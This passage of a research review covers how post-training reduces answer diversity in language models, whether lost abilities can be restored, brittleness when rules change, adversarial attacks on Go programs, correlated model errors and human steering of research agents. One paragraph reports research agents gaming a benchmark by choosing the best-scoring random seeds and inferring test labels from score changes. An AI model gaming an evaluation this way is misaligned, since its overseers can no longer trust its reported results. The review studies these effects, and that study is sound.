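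Models may also become alike by training on text written by other models. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained directly on GPT answers, and if other developers use the same sources, their models will pick up the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and some Qwen models tended to resemble even models from other families. This would happen if many developers had trained on those models' answers, but also if those models simply gave the most conventional answers, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of copying.

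Shared feedback could have a similar effect without any shared text. If raters everywhere prefer familiar wording, their feedback would push different companies' models in the same direction. GX-Chen and colleagues explain why the training objective leads each model to settle on few answers, but different models will settle on the same answers only if their starting points or rewards are similar.

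Comparing several developers' models before and after post-training would help separate these explanations. If the base models already favour the same answers, the cause is probably the text they learned from. If they differ at first and become more alike during post-training, shared feedback or shared teachers would be more likely. Telling those two apart would require models whose developers used human raters but no answers from other companies' models.

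It would also help to know how much people's answers to the same requests differ, since a model that writes about rivers 90% of the time might only be matching its human sources. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't include this comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three prompts, but left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

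## Whether lost variety means lost ability

When a trained model stops using a method, it may have lost the ability to use it, or it may still have the ability but never use it. The diversity scores in the last section don't show which has happened, because both produce the same narrow set of answers.

Three kinds of test can distinguish a model that has lost the ability to use a method from one that has only become less likely to start it. If the model is only less likely to start the method, the method should still turn up among enough answers, a different prompt should bring it out, and a little more training should make it common again. If the ability has gone, extra sampling and new prompts won't produce the method, and retraining should take about as long as teaching it for the first time.

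### Sampling hundreds of answers

Most of the evidence concerns RLVR, where a program can check hundreds of answers to each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

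The 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The trained model could solve only 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven, so training had apparently reduced the range of problems it could solve. Pass@256 also fell further as training went on. On a test set from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, it fell from 69.1% for the base model to 68.3% after 150 training steps, 66.6% after 300 and 63.9% after 450, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

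Later studies found smaller crossings or none. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems, and the base models overtook the trained ones only between 128 and 256 attempts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, averaged results across six mathematics tests and found no crossing by 64 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt, before and after | Many attempts, before and after |
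|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2%, 28.3% | 69.1%, 63.9% (k = 256) |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 10.3%, 19.8% | 61.6%, 61.4% (k = 256) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 19.8%, 28.3% | 68.3%, 66.8% (k = 256) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six tests (Zhou and Li) | 37.9%, 51.0% | 75.4%, 76.0% (k = 64) |
| Olmo 3 7B, six tests (Zhou and Li) | 44.7%, 61.3% | 78.1%, 82.8% (k = 64) |

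The "before" model for Olmo 3 is the one after SFT, so that row includes the effect of preference training as well as RLVR.

Luck may account for part of the base models' late advantage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests, the smaller base model gave 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts and the trained model gave 8.0, so the base model had more chances to guess correctly. But luck can't explain the whole advantage. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. They also found the late advantage in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests.

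A crossing doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability, either. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate to one in 1,000, that chance falls to 23%, so the problem will usually look unsolvable even though the model can still solve it.

### Problems the starting model never solved

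The opposing side points to tasks that the base model fails no matter how many times it tries. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that longer reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions.

*RL Grokking Recipe* has a starker example. A small Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems from a family called Manufactoria-HAS. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 problems. For anyone using the model, this is a new ability, though one could still say that training amplified something extremely rare.

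What the model has already learned seems to matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model with the component skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and that it still outperformed the starting model when both had up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had memorised examples of the finished task but lacked enough of the component skills, it matched the trained model by 32 attempts.

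Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They split a set of mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each part. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128 by 1.8 to 4.7 points on three tests, while the change from training on hard problems ranged from −0.9 to +1.1 points. When they trained four times as long on the hard problems, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on problems that the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve some problems while forgetting how to solve others, and on a mathematics test the forgetting outweighed the gains. That cannot happen on a task where the base model solves nothing, because it has no solutions to forget.

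Looking only at problems the base model failed can overstate the gains from training, because some of those failures were bad luck and the base model would solve a few of the problems on a second round of attempts. But luck doesn't explain why the gains grew with training, or why they were much smaller when the model trained on all the problems together.

Whether a model seems to have lost ability can also depend on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its pass@256 rose from 23% to 60% in the first 50 steps and then fell to 39% by step 275, so the finished model had more coverage than the base model but less than the step-50 checkpoint. Much of the early gain came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were valid.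 *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar early rise for a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 then levelled off while its pass@1 kept climbing.

A few demonstrations can increase the range of problems a model is able to solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models solved 226 of the 538 problems that they had been unable to solve before, and failed on 38 that they had previously solved. If chance were the only cause, gains and losses should have been about equal.

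Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low, though. One of the five models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first try and only 16.7% within 256 tries. It may often have run out of space or used the wrong format. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) raises this concern for the whole field, because a score under a length limit depends on both whether a model can solve a problem and whether it finishes in time. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly helps models finish and answer reliably.

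As of late 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' findings on ordinary RLVR for mathematics problems that a model can already sometimes solve. On such problems, training mostly makes existing solutions more likely and can make the model lose rare ones. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model. The exceptions come from long or staged training on unfamiliar tasks, or from a teacher's help.

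### Supplying the first step

Countdown has few enough solutions that a program can list them all, so Zhou and Li could see which ones their model stopped finding. From step 50 to step 275, the share of all correct solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Even on 58 problems that the model solved at both points, the share fell from 56% to 29%.

They then wrote the start of an answer, such as "Let me try: 4 \*", and had the model continue it. The model had used 28 opening moves at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given one of these openings, the later model reached a correct solution that used it 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier model. The later model could still complete these solutions at least about as well as before, but it no longer started them on its own.

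A Countdown answer is nearly finished once the first move is made, so this is an easy test. In longer mathematics problems, where hundreds of tokens follow the first calculation, Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that only the base model had used. The trained model still reached a valid solution 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that a few choices also account for most of what training adds. They let the base model write each answer, but at every word-piece they checked whether the trained model's first choice was different. It was about 4% of the time, and in those cases they used the trained model's choice. The combination was right on 19.0% of single attempts, almost as often as the trained model's 19.8%. Within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for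 the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore didn't require the full loss of variety. But this method requires running both models at every step.

### Changing the prompt

Users can't normally write the start of a model's answer, but they can change the request. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, the user asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities.

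In the earlier example of three equally good jokes, separate requests would usually produce the most common one. A single request for three different jokes could produce all three, because the model's input for each new joke includes the ones it has already written.

Asking for a list of answers seems to help more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

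Asking for a list doesn't restore all the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories from base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It tested ordinary requests, requests to brainstorm before writing, and requests for several varied stories in one conversation. With each method, the tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than the base models'.

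The chat format also narrows what a model writes. Chat systems wrap each message in a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking, and models write more varied stories when most of these markers are absent. Raising the temperature while keeping the template doesn't have the same effect. Removing the markers does little harm to scores on general knowledge tests, but models do worse at arithmetic and following instructions when the format differs from the one used in fine-tuning.

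All this can be reconciled with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the collapse is in the weights. The weights determine how a model responds to every prompt, so the same tendency can be strong under one prompt and weaker under another. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the written reasoning but left the request unchanged, so nothing in the request led the model to begin its answer differently. Asking for a list changes this, because each new item has to differ from those before it.

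The Countdown results fit this explanation. When Zhou and Li asked the model to use a different method, the share of solutions it found rose only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Each attempt was separate, so the model may have chosen the same "different" method each time. Raising the temperature had about the same effect, bringing the share to 12.7%, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 27.8% to 26.4%. Yue and colleagues also found that a higher temperature helped their trained models only slightly, and that these models still did worse than the base models.

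### Training a little more

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether a model can learn how varied its answers should be. The paper measures how often two independent answers match, then divides the model's rate by the rate among the human answers the model should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a higher ratio means it repeats itself more. For the three jokes, the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give a matching rate of 0.38. The trained model's shares of 78%, 17% and 5% give 0.64, so the ratio is about 1.7.

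The study fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. The improvement held for respondents whose answers weren't in the training data. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two started less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

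Fine-tuning on too few examples can reduce variety. One model began close to the human level on a US survey, rose to a ratio of 2.2 early in fine-tuning, and then recovered. Matching rates don't measure quality. The programming comparison counted any program that Python could read, whether or not it solved the problem, so it doesn't show how the change in variety affected accuracy.

Three thousand examples is very few compared with the millions in some SFT datasets, which suggests that the models already had most of the ability they needed. This result is weaker evidence about difficult skills, because choosing among a survey's listed answers requires no ability that training could have destroyed.

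Another approach restores part of an earlier version of the model. Zhou and Li blended nine layers of their finished Countdown model with the same layers from step 50. The share of solutions it found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, and accuracy didn't fall. Taking half the attempts from the step-50 model raised the share to 21.1%, but cut accuracy on a single attempt from 27.8% to 16.1%. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) similarly restores selected layers from the pre-trained model. This approach requires the earlier weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

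### Rewarding a set of answers

Developers could also prevent the loss by changing what training rewards. One option, mentioned earlier, is to optimise pass@k directly, which gives a group of k answers full reward if at least one is correct. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1).

With k = 8, this is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The same small improvement counts about 120 times as much on the harder problem, whereas in ordinary training it counts equally on both.

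This protects rare successes on hard problems, but not a second method on a problem the model always solves, because the first method already earns full reward. Preserving the second method requires a diversity bonus, which gives extra reward to answers that differ from the rest of the group. The developer then has to define "different" well enough that the model can't collect the bonus by changing a few words. The reward rescaling described earlier avoids the need for this definition by using the reference model's probabilities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model with several special markers, each for a different mode of answering, so users can switch between modes.

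Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a set of answers. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on one, two, four or eight correct solutions to each Countdown problem. When trained on one solution per problem, the model found 47% of all solutions to new problems. When trained on eight, it found 77%. One of these fine-tuned models was right on 33% of single attempts and found 71% of the solutions, while a model trained by RLVR was right on 43% but found only 27%. The variety may not survive later reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) warns that extra worked solutions don't help if training then collapses them into one dominant method.

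### Which losses are reversible

Lost variety is easiest to recover when the model can still write the missing answers but rarely does, as with less common jokes or product names. Asking for a list often brings these back, though not the base model's full range. Making the model's answers more varied when someone asks for just one generally takes retraining, and a few thousand well-chosen examples may be enough if the task is simple.

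The hardest cases to judge are problems that a model stops solving altogether. Zhou and Li's model solved 33 Countdown problems at step 50 that it could not solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Although sampling alone suggested that the ability had gone, when the researchers inserted a valid first move into the model's failed attempts at these problems, it went on to a correct solution using that move 18% of the time. They estimated that blind search would do so about 4% of the time.

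Those first moves came from a program that already had every solution. Nobody has such a program for open research questions, so a method that an AI system has stopped trying on them may be lost in practice even if the system could still carry it out. A person could sometimes bring it back by suggesting an unusual starting point, without knowing the rest of the solution.

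## Whether guided systems fail when conditions change

Losing an alternative method does the most harm when the usual method stops working. If guidance leaves a system with fewer methods, the system might be more likely to fail when conditions change, as Rogers' model predicts for heavy copiers. The evidence on AI systems is mixed. How well a system copes with change seems to depend more on which situations its guidance covered than on how much guidance it had.

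### How small mistakes grow

A system that learns by imitation is trained only on the situations its expert got into. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. When the program first drifts towards the edge, it has no example of what to do, so it is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

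*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can accumulate when a learner imitates an expert. If the learner makes a mistake with probability e in the situations the expert visits, the total over T steps can be as high as e × T², because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. Without that effect, the total would be about e × T. On some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T, so no better guarantee is possible in general.

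If e is one in a thousand, a learner that never recovers from its first slip will make about 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. A learner that recovers immediately from every slip would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then it performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

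With DAgger, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most about u × e × T, where u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 3, the learner in the example would make about 0.3 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 4.9. This assumes that its error rate stays at one in a thousand even though it has more situations to master. The corrections also help only if recovery is possible, so they wouldn't help if the first slip took the car over a cliff.

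DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. More guidance made these learners less brittle because it covered the situations their own mistakes led to. Many more hours of perfect driving would have added few examples of a car near the edge of the road.

In RLHF, people also respond to what the learner produces. This may partly explain why Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar requests at least as well as models trained by imitation alone.

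### New rules for language models

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning when the rules of a task change between training and test. One task is the card game from Lambert's example, in which the picture cards change value. In the other, a model follows directions through a city. It is trained to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". In both tasks, the prompt always states the rule.

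Chu and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some fine-tuning. They gave it either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computing power. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer, and the model could read the result and try again. The table shows the share of card games solved, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rule.

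| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning still needed some imitation first. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT on the card game, every run failed because the base model rambled instead of giving an answer that the program could check. But after too much SFT on the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance under the new one.

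*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a collapse like the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% and found a cause other than lost ability. It tested models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When models that had learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" had to use numbers, letters or symbols instead, their success rate fell almost to zero.

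Lin and colleagues then built a fake test in which the prompt asked for the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. The models did about as well as they had under the original rules. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

More varied guidance reduced the problem. Each new training example used four random words as commands, and the prompt explained what they meant. After this training, the models did much better with commands they had never seen and performed almost as before with the original ones.

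SFT needed examples that included written reasoning to solve harder puzzles, with larger grids or a second box. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, these examples came from a model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same task. Imitation passed on what that model had found by trial and error, so the result doesn't show that imitation could have replaced trial and error.

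In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one correct solution per problem did worse, but the comparison was uneven because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT also used eight attempts per problem, including wrong ones, it did about as well. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the attempts came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

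The larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods. Models trained on them used those methods more often on the new tasks and solved more questions with them. This suggests that varied examples help a model solve new problems, although the number of examples also grew.

Part of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in which most questions have ten options, four of the seven models that learned from one solution per problem scored below 4%. Random guessing would score higher, so these models were probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

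Other studies may have stopped training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little outside mathematics, and some of its scores had fallen. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Training on lower-quality solutions instead cut the programming score to 20.4%.

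Ren and colleagues think the long solutions teach a habit of checking and backtracking, and that this habit is what carries over. If so, these examples may help as DAgger's corrections do, by showing how to recover from a mistake. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions without learning to reason better. The training also made the stronger models more willing to answer harmful requests.

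Chu and colleagues' result therefore holds for narrow, repetitive examples but not for imitation in general.

### Instructions that stop working

Conditions also change when a user wants something that training discouraged. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and then tested whether instructions could still get them to favour the other. The disagreements were about everyday choices that reflect cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each training run used 219 to 254 questions about one value, and the tests used new questions about the same value.

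Dierking and colleagues call a model steerable on a question if it picks the matching answer both when told to take one side and when told to take the other. A model that ignores the instruction always fails, and one that guesses passes a quarter of the time. They also measured recognition, or whether the model can tell which answer belongs to which side. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
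|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side when given no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer belongs to which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Most of the loss came early. After 48 of more than 1,300 training updates, the model followed both instructions on only 27% of questions.

DPO had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the strength of the KL penalty (beta). The model stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions with a beta of 2, but on fewer than 25% with a beta of 0.05, which is within the range Slocum and colleagues consider typical. RLHF also made Llama-3.1 less steerable. Each of the three methods started from an untouched copy of a model, so the study shows that any of them can reduce steerability, but not which causes most of the reduction when a developer uses them in sequence.

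The damage was much smaller when Llama-3.1 answered in its own words. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully takes the side the instruction asked for. When the instruction was to argue against the trained side, answers scored 6.3 before SFT and 5.1 afterwards, so the model still leaned the way it was told, but less strongly.

The last column of the table shows that the loss was reversible, like many of the losses in the previous section. Training the model only to recognise the two sides made it steerable again while barely changing its default. Some of this recovery may have come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. Failure to recognise the other side can't fully explain the loss, because in a second experiment with American survey questions about politics, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13%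 to 33%.

This was a controlled experiment, and developers normally train models on many values at once. In both this experiment and the Sokoban study, the correct answer in training never depended on an instruction about which side to take or which command to use. Training of this kind does not reinforce a model's use of such instructions.

### Self-play leaves gaps too

A program that learns from its own games can also be brittle, which suggests that human guidance is not the main cause of brittleness. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, learned by playing against itself, with some help from hand-built features of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo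 at superhuman settings.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo looked further ahead, running ten million search steps per move. It also beat other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to beat them with the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

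- KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the trick. This stopped the original adversary completely. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won up to 92% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The final version of KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of its computing power, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
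- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. The ring attack still worked.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that meets only opponents of its own strength that reason the same way may gain little from exploring unusual positions. Self-play may therefore leave a program unprepared for situations it never creates, much as imitation leaves a learner unprepared for situations its expert avoided.

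KataGo is still a strong player despite the attacks, because ordinary opponents rarely stumble on the trick. This kind of brittleness matters most when somebody is searching for a weakness. The Go results show that a system can be brittle without having learned from human games, but they don't show whether human games would have made it more robust. People did improve KataGo's defences a little by writing the first of the added positions by hand.

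### When several models fail together

A population can survive one member's blind spot if the others don't share it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

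Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions, each model is wrong 10% of the time, and a user goes with the majority. In the middle row of the table, half of each model's mistakes come from a cause that affects all five at once, and the other half are independent.

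| How the five models fail | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Half of the mistakes shared | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

If five models share half of their mistakes, the majority is wrong about six times as often as it would be if the models were independent, and all five are about 5,000 times as likely to be wrong together.

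*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for this loss. If the errors of N models have an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models that estimated unknown quantities. At that level, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones and five are worth about 1.5.

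Larger models also share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 frontier models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is about twice as many as a statistical model predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, although mistakes in the answer key could account for some of it.

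Voting can even give worse answers than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often chose the same plausible wrong answer.

Shared mistakes can also affect the people whom models judge. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this increase is reasonable, because competent recruiters would also turn down the same unsuitable applicants.

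None of this shows that human guidance makes models fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists training on human feedback as one possible cause of shared errors, along with overlapping training text and similar designs, but doesn't test them separately. Models may also share errors because some questions are hard for everyone. The before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for similar answers would also work for shared errors.

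### How often conditions change

Rogers' model predicts that copiers lose most just after the world changes. Chu and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since the models that imitated did worst under the new rule. But Lin and colleagues largely removed the problem while still using imitation, by drawing examples from many slightly different worlds. Rogers' copiers can't learn from varied examples, because each of them copies a single behaviour. The Go results don't fit the model, in which individual learners always find the right behaviour. KataGo learned mostly by trial and error and still had a serious gap in its play.

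The language-model tests were also easier than Rogers' in one way, because the prompt stated the new rule and the model only had to apply it. The snerdwumps in Rogers' model are not told when their environment changes.

Rogers' model also predicts that heavy copying becomes less worthwhile as conditions change more often. None of these experiments on trained models tested that prediction. Chu and colleagues switched each rule once, Dierking and colleagues varied the strength of training, and Tseng and colleagues varied the defence. Lin and colleagues came closest, because their commands either stayed fixed throughout training or changed with every example. But they didn't vary how often the rules changed after training.

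Collins and colleagues tried three rates of change in their model of people who learn from AI. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) describes a similar simulation with three AI systems but only one rate, a 0.0001 chance of change per step over 4,000 steps. A run would contain 0.4 changes on average, and about two-thirds of runs would contain none, so this simulation provides little evidence about how copiers cope with change.

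Researchers could test this directly by training agents with different mixtures of imitation and trial and error, then giving them a long series of tasks while they continue to learn. The rules would change every ten tasks for some agents and every thousand for others. If Rogers' model applies, the agents that imitate most should do best when changes are rare and fall behind when changes are frequent.

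## What happens when people steer research agents

People can vary the guidance they give research agents during a search. They can give one team of agents a set of directions, leave another team alone, and compare what each tries and how well it does. Two Anthropic studies did this in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

### Nine vague directions

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a model with four billion parameters using only labels from a weaker model with half a billion. The weaker model labeled which of two chat answers was better and was often wrong, and the agents never saw the correct labels. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

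Each team had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked separately but shared their findings and code. Each agent in the directed team started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, while all nine in the undirected team started with the same prompt.

The undirected agents soon settled on a few families of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents kept using methods from many of the eleven families. Their team also improved faster and finished with a higher score. Its best method scored 0.97 after 800 hours of agent time over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

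The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 comes from comparing agents with people, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving directions. The 0.97 is also probably too high. Agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and some kept whichever random seed scored best or worked out test labels by changing one answer and watching the score. The winning method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and programming. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

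Some of the directed team's variety comes from the design, since its agents were sent to nine different starting places. The agents also stayed apart even though they could read about each other's successes, which is more informative.

The directions may have worked simply because they differed from one another. Copies of one model with one prompt tend to make the same first choice, as in the map-search game where almost every agent began at the exact centre. Nine directions drawn at random from a list might have helped as much as nine chosen by a researcher, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this. They report that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers expected to fail. If the researchers had assigned only directions they expected to succeed, they would have excluded some that did.

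More detailed guidance led to worse results in development runs before the main experiment. Agents given a fixed workflow, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to full training, did worse than agents given none. Wen and colleagues think the workflow stopped agents from adapting to the idea at hand. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent following the workflow rushed into full training, whereas an agent without a workflow would first run a small experiment to check the assumption.

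Starting from a pool of specific ideas also did much worse than starting from vague directions. Claude wrote the specific ideas, so this result does not show how human ideas would do. Many of them were again about self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice after agents had committed to them. Wen and colleagues did not validate any of these preliminary findings at full scale.

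### Full proposals from researchers

Four months later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested much more specific guidance in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed across several benchmarks.

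The researchers collected 30 written proposals from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to specify the training objective and the data. The researchers then started one run from each proposal and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. The guided agents had to implement the proposal faithfully before trying to improve on it, but they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

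A second experiment tested whether variety among the proposals would help. It used one fault, giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each team had five agents. Seven teams were given no human idea, seven were given one idea for all their agents to share, and seven were given a different idea for each agent.

Teams with five different ideas searched more widely at first. Their early idea entropy was 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally used families of methods, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the search, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average score, though the difference was within the margin of error.

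This experiment used only seven proposals. Each team with five different proposals got a random five of the seven, so any two such teams shared at least three. These proposals didn't help on this problem, but a different set might have.

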